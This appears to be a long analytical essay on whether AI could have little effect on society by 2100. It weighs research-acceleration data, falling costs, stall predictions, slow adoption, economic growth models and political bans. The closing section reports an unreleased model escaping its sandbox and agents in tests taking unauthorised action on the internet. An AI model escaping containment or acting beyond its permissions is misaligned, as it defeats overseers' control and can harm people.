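METR's study of Anthropic also covers models that the company hasn't released. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason.

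Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates of the speedup from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what its researchers found most informative. These are good reasons to doubt that progress has doubled, but not that it has continued, since even the lowest estimate, 1.1, means that Anthropic has sped up slightly.

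### Real work inside AI companies

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from the AI companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports how often coding agents finish the research tasks that its staff give them. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam notes that OpenAI's models completed tasks of under 15 minutes without help only 86% of the time. He estimates that the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time is about 15 minutes. Extrapolating from Epoch's index gives about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long. The models' results in July were similar to their average for the first seven months of the year.

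On this reading, AI was progressing rapidly on tests but very little at work. OpenAI's next report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), suggests somewhat more progress at work. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not account for all of the increase.

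Naam's November estimate, which allows for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, is still only 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Both descriptions of OpenAI can be accurate, because an 80% horizon depends on where success first drops below 80%, and agents can get much better at long tasks while still failing a fifth of fairly short ones. At a 50% success rate, OpenAI's October horizon would be close to two hours or more. An employer who wants to leave AI unsupervised should care about Naam's figure, but one who can easily check the result and try again should care more about the 46%.

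OpenAI's agents finished 35% of tasks that were at least four hours long, more than would be expected from the common argument that small errors compound until long tasks become impossible. If an agent succeeds at each 16-minute piece of work 80% of the time, and its failures are independent, it should finish a four-hour task, which has 15 such pieces, with probability 0.8^15, or about 3.5%. The agents presumably correct many of their mistakes, or some tasks are much easier for them than others.

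AI's success varies widely between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. This unevenness could keep AI out of many jobs for years, because an employer can't remove a person from a process if AI does even one of its steps badly.

Naam still expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology". He argues that a sudden jump to superintelligence is unlikely soon, because the feedback from AI into AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His data are strong evidence against some forecasts for 2027, but much weaker evidence against AI reaching level 8 by 2100.

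### Whether humans stay cheaper

AI-Fizzle could happen even if AI keeps improving, as long as AI that is good enough for a job costs more than the person who does it now. Recent research on prices makes this testable, but different ways of measuring the price give very different answers.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out what it cost to run models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token, which accounts for newer models' habit of using far more tokens. They then fitted the equation

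log(price) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂t,

where t is time, so β₂ is the rate at which the price changes for a fixed score. The table gives their results for the models that offered the best value when they appeared.

| Benchmark | Skill tested | Yearly fall in price for a fixed score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
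| OTIS Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software result rests on only 13 data points, and its interval includes a price increase. The other two results are clearer. The price of the performance available last year has been falling very fast.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both can happen. If the price of computing falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the better score costs ten times as much as the old one did. On the science benchmark, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending.

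Most jobs need a certain level of performance rather than a record score, and once some model has reached that level, its price can fall. Someone who looks only at the newest models will miss this and think that Aaronson and Barak's cost scenario is coming true. Suppose a person charges $50 for a task, and the first AI that can do it equally well costs $5,000. If the price falls fivefold a year, AI becomes cheaper than the person in just under three years. If it falls by a factor of only 1.7 a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the weakest group of models on the science test, that takes almost nine years. Both periods are short compared with the time left until 2100.

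AI would remain too expensive for wide use only if the price of a fixed level of performance stopped falling early, or if AI never reached the level that most jobs need. The second case amounts to a stall in capability. It is more plausible than it looks from benchmark scores, because a job may need 99.9% accuracy, and going from 95% to 99.9% could cost far more than reaching 95% did.

Zhu's study gives some reason to think that prices may be falling more slowly now. It covers 3,208 models and estimates how posted prices changed after adjusting for quality. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given quality fell by about 40% a year (95% confidence interval roughly 10% to 59%), but it didn't fall at all in the last seven months of that period.

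A 40% fall is much smaller than a fivefold one, but Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on offer, including many that a careful buyer would ignore. At Zhu's rate, the price of the $5,000 task in the example would take about nine years to fall to $50.

Customers care more about the price of a finished task than about the price of a token. An early version of Zhu's paper reported a result for the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew that result in November 2026. Estimates of the yearly change in the logarithm of this price range from −0.58 to +0.79, depending on the method and period, and every confidence interval includes zero. The token counts come from a single set of measurements in the summer of 2026, so the data can't show how models' use of tokens changed or settle whether the price per task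 has kept falling. A report by Emberson and Roodman, which Zhu cites, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's per-task data cover too few of the same models to test that estimate.

*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compares the cost of AI agents on data-analysis tasks at list prices from October 2026. GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 per task, about 150 times as much as the Chinese model GLM, which cost 5.5 cents. Even $8.46 is less than a data analyst earns in an hour, though a fair comparison would add the cost of checking the answer.

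Heavy use of the best models is expensive. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at customer prices, and agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. That comes to roughly $53 per agent-hour, though the median and the time estimate may describe different researchers. Most American workers earn less than that in an hour. But an agent-hour may produce much more than a human hour, and the researchers clearly value the agents. When OpenAI surveyed 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months rather than lose the agents. The choice was hypothetical and the respondents work for the company that sells the agents, so their answers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of how much the agents are worth.

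### The stall predicted in 2025

Predictions that progress is about to stop have been wrong before, and a recent one can be checked in detail. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people who had expected a leap found it merely decent. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) was drafted before the launch and, according to the post, needed no changes afterwards. The computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* (2025) whether existing AI was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while".

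Newport attributed the big improvements in GPT-3 and GPT-4 to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In his account, companies found after GPT-4 that larger models and more text brought smaller gains, so they turned to post-training, which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of task. He compared this to tuning a car instead of building a more powerful one. He therefore expected products to improve gradually, without more large leaps in ability.

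AI still made large advances after GPT-5's release. OpenAI's figure of 16.4 index points a year covers exactly that period, and within fifteen months AI had proved the Riemann Hypothesis and coding agents had changed how programmers work. Pretraining may not have been exhausted. Zvi's *AI #196* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how its pretrained models had become better at predicting text, although companies choose which figures to publish.

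Newport was at least right that the gains would be uneven. Post-training works best where a computer can check the answer, because the developer can then generate unlimited practice problems. Naam thinks this is why AI has become superhuman in games and the most formal parts of mathematics but remains much weaker at messier work. If most of the economy is messier work, AI could keep breaking records in mathematics and still have a modest effect on everything else.

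The best-known technical critics haven't changed their minds. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, still calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). Marcus predicted that nobody would build AGI in 2026 or 2027, that language models would remain unreliable, and that making them larger would bring diminishing returns. In September 2026 he disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

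Marcus and Newport could both be right without AI having little effect by 2100, because they are criticising a method of building AI. Marcus expects work on alternatives to grow, including world models, which learn how their surroundings behave, and neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules. He thinks this variety could lead to real progress. A reader of Newport's post objected to its title on similar grounds, writing that AI is a much broader field than language models and that large language models didn't exist until 2018. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that researchers have yet to discover, and offers the human brain as proof that such a thing is possible.

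The brain shows that matter can think on about 20 watts, but not that engineers will build something similar this century. The sun also shows that fusion works, and there are still no fusion power stations. But more than seven decades remain, and the chance that researchers will have found a better method grows with each one. If current methods stalled and researchers had a 10% chance of finding a much better one in each decade, the chance that they would find none in seven decades would be 0.9^7, or 48%. At 20% per decade, it would be 21%.

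Someone who gives the current methods a 50% chance of stalling soon would then put the probability that AI never gets much better at between 10% and 24%. The earlier illustration for the middle threshold used 30%, which looks too high. If we use 15% and keep the other invented numbers, the chance that AI's effect stays below level 8 falls from about 24% to about 17%.

### A stall from 2026

The date of a stall matters as much as its probability. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, recalls that in 2023 a language model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. If progress had stopped then, people would have been left with a chatbot that wrote fluently and made things up. The arguments for a stall have hardly changed since, but a stall today would leave people with far more useful AI, including agents that finish nearly half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI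 without help.

It would also keep getting cheaper for a while. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware improvements alone cut the cost of a given amount of computing by about 30% a year. If that continued for ten years, without better models or software, the task that costs $8.46 on GPT-6 Astra would cost about 24 cents. Many uses that are too expensive in 2026 would become routine.

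So a sceptic who claims that AI will stay below level 8 has to argue that even very cheap AI with 2026 capabilities would affect society less than the car or the internet. In the earlier illustration, the chance of that was 60%. The figure should have been much higher for a stall in 2023, and it will be lower if the stall comes in 2030. The date matters much less for the high threshold, level 9, because only much better AI could reach it.

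## Whether capable AI could still change little

AI could keep improving and getting cheaper and still have little effect on society, either because people and institutions take a long time to adopt it or because the work it can't do limits the value of the work it can. Most people who make these arguments expect AI's effects to be slow, but few expect them to be small. Slow change can still add up to a great deal over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100.

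### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy and society on a "timescale of decades", according to *Lab vs. Life*, a summary that both reviewed in draft. They aren't predicting a small impact. Their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet, both 8s on Silver's scale.

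Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the essay's distinction between AI methods, applications and adoption, which move at different speeds. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan uses programming as an example. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves, and people change their habits to take full advantage of it only later. A company can train a new model in months, but a hospital may need years to change its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

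Developers also need feedback from the later stages to improve the earlier ones. AlphaZero, a chess program, could lose a million games without hurting anyone, and it became better than any human in history after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's driverless cars have taken about twenty years because their makers have to test each version on real roads, where mistakes can injure people.

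Many uses of AI are more like driving than chess. Companies rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, so a developer can't simply train a model on it. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Hospitals therefore have good reason to test similar products slowly.

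Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between trying AI and relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since, though many of the firms that reported using AI in 2026 still didn't seem to do much with it.

*Lab vs. Life* suggests two ways AI might spread faster than earlier technologies. AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas employers had to reorganise jobs around earlier machines. Companies that adopted AI quickly could also take business from cautious ones, as Uber did by disregarding taxi laws.

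These are good reasons to expect shorter delays within companies, especially if AI becomes as capable as a skilled employee, but weaker reasons to expect them where institutions are slow on purpose. AI might write a drug approval application in an afternoon, but the trial would still have to last long enough to show whether patients got better. Regulators are also likely to be less forgiving of a hospital that breaks the rules than they were of Uber.

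Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but this already looks doubtful. In the donation experiment described earlier, AI increased giving by about three times as much as professional canvassers did. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice, so the result doesn't refute the prediction, but it suggests that it's possible to be much more persuasive than trained people are. Their case for slow adoption doesn't depend on this prediction.

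*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may be right, but people's reasons for liking the essay have no bearing on how quickly hospitals adopt software.

### Electric factories and the J-curve

Narayanan compares AI to the electrification of factories, which took decades to bring much benefit. In a typical nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. When electricity became available in the 1880s, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts. This saved some fuel but left the work much as it was.

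The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They no longer had to line up machines under a shaft, so they could arrange them in the order the work required and use lighter, single-storey buildings. Most owners made these changes only when they built a new factory. Productivity in American manufacturing surged in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened. Anyone who judged electricity by factory output in 1900 would have rated it far below an 8.

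Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose 100 workers make 100 chairs a day, and their employer asks ten of them to reorganise the workshop around a new machine. Output falls to 90 chairs, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten workers are creating something valuable. When they go back to making chairs, the workshop produces 115 a day. Productivity is now 15% higher than at the start and 28% higher than at its lowest point. The statistics understate the machine's benefit at first and then overstate how quickly it arrives.

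In February 2026, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that AI had reached the rising part of the J-curve. He estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the ten-year average, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. He cited official statisticians' cut to their count of jobs added that year, from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy kept growing. Fortune (2026) quotes Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, as saying "Maybe not" about the J-curve. Slok saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation.

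Slok's caution looks better supported. The official figures described earlier show slower productivity growth in 2025 than in 2024, when fewer companies used AI. Brynjolfsson also co-founded an AI consulting firm, which gives him a financial interest in the optimistic view. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research, finds gains mostly in studies of individual tasks and workplaces, and says it is too early for the effects of AI agents to appear in economy-wide figures.

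The J-curve is hard to test early on. A company that wastes two years on a useless machine also loses output at first, so a useless technology and a valuable one can look the same in the early statistics. If AI took forty years from the release of ChatGPT to pay off, in line with the electric factories, the gains would arrive in the early 2060s, with nearly four decades of the century left. AI could therefore look disappointing in 2040 or 2050 and still have a large effect by 2100.

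### Acemoglu's 0.66%

The best-known estimate of a small economic effect comes from Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first a working paper in 2024, used a version of Hulten's theorem. It gives the rise in total factor productivity (TFP) as

TFP gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving.

If haircuts make up 1% of the economy and become 10% cheaper to provide, the whole economy gains about 0.1%.

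Acemoglu started with an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of the work in the economy, weighted by its value. He assumed that automating about 23% of this work would be worth the money within ten years, which left 4.6% of all work. Experiments suggested that AI saved about 27% of the labour cost of a task. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so the saving on the total cost of a task was about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a saving across the economy of about 0.66% over ten years, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

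*Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives Acemoglu's estimate as roughly 0.55%. He thinks even this may be too high, because most of the evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI.

Acemoglu's estimate of the share of tasks affected by AI has held up well. *AI Economics* (2026) compares his inputs with figures that Anthropic published in January 2026, based on the tasks for which people used Claude. Those tasks accounted for 18 to 20% of wages, almost the same as his estimate. But both figures describe language models at a particular time, and the share would grow if AI learned to do more kinds of work.

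The 23% is easier to doubt. Acemoglu took it from research on computer vision, where a company often has to pay for its own system before it can automate anything. A company can try a language model for a few dollars, and the price of a given level of performance has been falling quickly. Anthropic's calculation leaves out the 23% adjustment on the grounds that people wouldn't use Claude if it weren't worthwhile. That probably goes too far, since every employer won't necessarily use AI for a task just because some people do.

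Of Acemoglu's inputs, the cost saving has changed most. In the 2022 and 2023 experiments he used, AI made people 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast. In Anthropic's data for late 2025, tasks went 9 to 12 times as fast, which saves about 90% of the time. If we replace Acemoglu's 27% cost saving with 90% and keep his other inputs, the productivity gain over ten years rises from 0.66% to about 2.2%. If we also drop his assumption that only 23% of exposed tasks will be profitable to automate in that time, the gain rises to nearly 10%, or almost one percentage point a year. Anthropic's estimate was 1.8 points a year, which falls to between 0.7 and 1.2 after adjustments.

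But a speed-up within a conversation overstates the benefit to the economy. People choose to give Claude the tasks it does well, and they may spend time later checking its answers. The software developers described earlier wrote many times more code with AI but released only 30% more software.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses nearly the same formula but reaches a much larger number, about 20% over ten years. It draws on newer experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers that found gains about three times as large as Acemoglu's figure, and it assumes that better models will cut the time per task by another 8% a year. It then multiplies 19.9% of tasks by a productivity gain of 175.1% and a labour share of 57%.

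But Acemoglu's formula uses the cost saving on each task, which cannot exceed 100%. If a worker produces 175% more per hour, the labour cost of each task falls by about 64%. Using that figure reduces the gain from 20% to about 7%, and restoring the 23% reduces it to below 2%. Most of the difference between the two papers therefore comes from how they apply the formula, not from the new experiments.

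A different objection is that Acemoglu left out the most important effects. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* points out that he covers existing tasks but dismisses faster research in a single sentence. It suggests that productivity growth could double if AI let more scientific fields rely on large amounts of computing. Total factor productivity in American business has grown by about 1.2% a year since 1950, so doubling that rate would add about 18 times as much growth each year as Acemoglu estimates. So far there is little direct evidence of such a speedup. AlphaFold changed which proteins biologists study but may not have increased the total amount of research.

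The calculation also leaves out new tasks. An economist in 1890 who asked how electricity would reduce the cost of existing work could have counted lamps and factory motors, but not radio or refrigerators. Acemoglu replies that some new tasks, such as manipulating people online, may add to GDP while making society worse off. That is a fair point about welfare, but such harms would still be effects on society.

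His 0.66% estimate measures how much tools similar to GPT-4 would save on work that people already did. It is probably too low even for ten years, and it was not a forecast for 2100.

### Bottleneck tasks

Acemoglu's formula works best for small cost savings. If AI made half of all work free, the benefit would depend on how much the economy's output still relied on the other half. A restaurant with free cooking would still need waiters, and a drug company with free ideas would still have to run trials. A bottleneck is a task that AI cannot do, or is not allowed to do, that limits how much the automated tasks around it can add.

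Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links and model them with the kind of formula that Demirer and colleagues used for software. In a simplified form, total output is

Y = (Σ aᵢYᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Yᵢ is the output of task i, aᵢ is its weight, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below 1, the economy needs every task, and even an infinite amount of one can't replace the rest.

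With two equally important groups of tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula reduces to

1/Y = ½(1/Y₁) + ½(1/Y₂).

Suppose people do all the work and both groups start with an output of 1, so that Y is also 1. If AI makes the first group's output free and unlimited, its term disappears, so 1/Y is ½ and total output doubles. If the people who used to do those tasks move to the second group, Y₂ doubles and 1/Y falls to ¼, so total output is four times its starting level.

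More generally, if AI makes a share s of tasks free, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)) when nobody changes jobs, and by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ)) when all the workers who did those tasks move to the remaining ones.

| Share of tasks made free | Elasticity | Output if nobody changes jobs | Output if freed workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
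| One half | 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| One half | 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 95% | 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |

The last column assumes that a redundant accountant can immediately become a good nurse or electrician, so the true gain would be smaller, at least for a generation.

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which makes the gains from partial automation small. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, and making all of it free would raise output by only about 1%. They estimate that the work people can do at a computer makes up a third of the economy. If AI did all of that work and nobody changed jobs, output would rise by just under a fifth.

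Computers are their best example of why the elasticity is probably low. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies should spend a growing share of their money on it. Instead, the share of income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* makes the same point by noting that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times more productive.

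This is good evidence about computers that need a person to tell them what to calculate, but weaker evidence about AI that can decide for itself, because that AI would take over some of the bottleneck tasks as well as speeding up the rest. Estimates of the elasticity also come from decades when machines replaced only some kinds of work.

The bottom row of the table shows that bottlenecks can be permanent without keeping AI's effect small. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may still be doing for decades, such as rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class or looking after a confused patient at night. If such tasks made up 5% of the economy and AI did everything else at no cost, output would still be at least 3.6 times as high. Growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people got better at the remaining 5%, but by then society would already be very different.

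Bottlenecks also limit AI's benefits more than its harms. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that breaking a single link in a chain can do great damage. An AI that excelled only at hacking would add little to output, because the economy needs many other things, but it could shut down a bank. A strong case for bottlenecks is therefore no reason to expect AI's harms to be small.

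### Slow acceleration and explosive growth

Jones and Tonetti also simulated how automation might proceed. In their model, machines gradually take over tasks, including research, and the resulting ideas help automate further tasks. They ran the model with two sets of numbers. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of American business, and in the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

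In the slower version, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The results for the next 75 years look the same whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3% of tasks to people forever. In the faster version, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need a person.

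Neither version is a forecast, and the details are uncertain. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. They estimate that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but that minimum falls to 0.1 points if the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported. The faster version also starts with growth of 4.2% a year in 2020, well above any rate the American economy has sustained since.

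The results have changed between drafts too. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes 4% higher output by 2040. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives growth of 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario, compared with just under 10% in the late March draft.

The case for much faster growth is that AI could let a country add workers as quickly as it adds machines. Today, a richer country can build more factories, but it can't quickly produce more workers to run them, so each extra machine adds less output. If AI and robots could do everything workers do, a country that doubled its output could also double its workforce. Some of the new workers would do research, which would make the next ones better or cheaper. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy and a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu both describe how this might lead to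 explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but they don't think high confidence is justified.

Jones and Tonetti's model contains the same feedback loop, and they measure its strength with a number, Φ. If Φ is below 1, each round of the loop adds less than the one before, and growth eventually settles at

g = Φn/(1 − Φ),

where n is population growth. If Φ is above 1, each round adds more, and growth keeps accelerating. Their slower version has a Φ of 0.95, so with population growing by 1% a year, growth would eventually reach 19% a year. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%. If the population stopped growing, the formula would give zero in both cases. The economy approaches these rates so slowly that they hardly affect this century.

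In the faster version, Φ is 2.06. In a simple equation for runaway growth, dX/dt = gX^Φ with X starting at 1, X reaches infinity after 1/((Φ − 1)g) years. With an initial growth rate of 4.2%, that takes about 22 years. The full model takes about 40 years because of the bottlenecks. Growth would run into limits on energy, land or materials long before income became infinite.

Explosive growth therefore requires AI and robots to do nearly all tasks, including physical work and research. New ideas must not become so much harder to find that the difficulty cancels out the extra research. There must also be enough energy and materials, and governments must allow all of this.

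*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because its author expects automation earlier than Jones does. Both sides accept that people will remain essential for some tasks for a while, and they disagree mainly about how long. Nothing in the economic data so far suggests that 30% growth is coming, but those data mostly reflect AI that couldn't work alone for long.

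### When slow also means little

The table shows how much higher output would be if AI raised the annual growth rate by a fixed amount from 2026 onward. The amounts are far too small to produce explosive growth.

| Extra growth per year | Higher output by 2040 | Higher output by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 1% | 8% |
| 0.5 percentage points | 7% | 45% |
| 1 percentage point | 15% | 109% |

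If AI added half a percentage point to annual growth, few people would notice in any single year. Output would be only 7% higher by 2040 than without it, but almost 50% higher by 2100. Even if AI did nothing for growth until 2066 and then added one point a year, output in 2100 would be about 40% higher.

The table assumes that the gains continue, and how long they last matters at least as much as how large they are at first. If Acemoglu's 0.66% is a one-time saving that ends after ten years, the total in 2100 is still 0.66%, but if AI keeps adding at the same annual rate, the total is about 5%. Jones and Tonetti cite a rival estimate by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel of 0.7 points a year over the next decade, which would add up to about 7% if the gains stopped after ten years and 68% if they continued until 2100.

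There is no official way to convert economic output into a level on Silver's scale, but a rough comparison with the past is possible. American productivity grew roughly one percentage point a year faster for about a decade after 1995, and economists attribute much of this to computers and the internet. The faster growth added about 10% to output. AI that added 0.1 percentage points to annual growth until 2100 would raise output by nearly as much, so on economic grounds alone it might come close to level 8.

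AI could also have a large effect without accelerating growth. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, cars and the internet did not permanently raise that rate, but growth would probably have slowed without new technologies to replace the old ones. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity since then. Suppose growth would fall to 1% a year without AI, and AI keeps it at 2%. The growth rate would look ordinary, but output in 2100 would be about twice as high as it would have been without AI.

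Slow change is therefore very unlikely to count as little change on the low threshold. It could on the middle threshold if AI's gains stopped early, or if bottleneck tasks covered so much of the economy that even excellent AI added only a few per cent. In either case, AI's effects outside the economy would also have to stay limited. In the earlier illustration, much better AI had a 10% chance of staying below level 8, but that figure covered only restrictions and war. If we raise it to 13% to allow for slow adoption and bottlenecks, the overall chance of little impact on the middle threshold rises from about 17% to about 19%.

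Slow change matters most for the high threshold. Average incomes have risen more than tenfold since the industrial revolution began, so an AI that merely doubled output by 2100 would fall well short of that threshold. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about everything and AI turns out to be as important as electricity, it would still count as having had little effect by this measure.

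## Whether bans, war or collapse could keep AI's impact small

AI's effect could stay small even if the technology works well and people want it, because governments could ban it or a war could destroy the factories that make its chips. Aaronson and Barak ask whether AI could "fizzle by political fiat", and note that many people would say this happened to nuclear power.

### Why nuclear power fell short

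In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". By the early 1970s the commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors in 2000, but the actual number was just over 100.

Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from a peak of 17.5% in 1996 to 8.8% in 2025, according to *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green, 2026). Green is a critic of the industry, but the industry's own figures, in the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025*, are almost the same. The share fell because the world's electricity supply grew faster than nuclear output. Reactors produced a record amount of electricity in 2025, but output outside China was 14% lower than in 2006.

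Some people blame politics for nuclear power's shortfall. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 frightened the public, and regulators imposed new rules on half-built reactors, which made them slower and more expensive to finish. In France, where the government strongly backed nuclear power, it still supplies about two thirds of the electricity. Others blame cost. American utilities had started cancelling reactor orders before Three Mile Island, as interest rates rose and electricity demand grew more slowly than expected. Even in France, the newest reactor started up twelve years late and cost about four times its original budget.

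The two explanations overlap, since safety rules are one reason reactors cost so much. Politics clearly mattered in Germany, which shut down working reactors it had already paid to build. But the more of the shortfall is due to cost, the less we can learn from nuclear power about a ban on AI, because the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly.

Politics also came nowhere near ending nuclear power worldwide. The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'* lists five countries that have abandoned it: Italy, Kazakhstan, Lithuania, Germany and Taiwan. Another 31 still run reactors. Taiwan finished its phase-out only in 2025 and has already begun a process that could reverse it, according to nuclear-news' *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026 is out* (2026). Nuclear power, the standard example of a political fizzle, still supplies about 9% of the world's electricity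 and probably belongs at level 7, above the low threshold.

### How far AI resembles nuclear power

A government that wanted to stop AI could start with the few companies that train the most advanced models, or the even fewer chip manufacturers they depend on. Data centres, like reactors, are large and need a lot of local infrastructure, so their neighbours can block them. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in the November 2026 American elections, and says that about 33 restrictive ones passed. Those voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, and the measures may only have moved the data centres somewhere else.

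AI companies have also had accidents that frightened people, including the break-in at Hugging Face. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links bills in the United States and Britain to growing fears that AI systems will escape human control. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot". No AI accident has yet been as deadly as Chernobyl, but one that deadly could quickly make a ban popular.

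However, AI is much harder to remove than a reactor. German officials could check that every reactor had closed, but anyone who downloaded a model before a ban could go on running it, and officials would have no way to confirm that every copy was gone.

Users would also object more to a ban on AI than to a ban on nuclear power. When Germany closed its reactors, other power stations supplied the electricity, so most households noticed little. People who lost AI would have to do the work themselves or pay somebody else to do it. A government could lose an election over that, so restrictions on new models will probably come before any attempt to withdraw existing ones.

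### Pauses, promises and bills

So far, most restraint on AI development has come from the companies themselves, and it has been brief. In August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Anthropic then halted some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, after agents in its tests took unauthorised action on the internet, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

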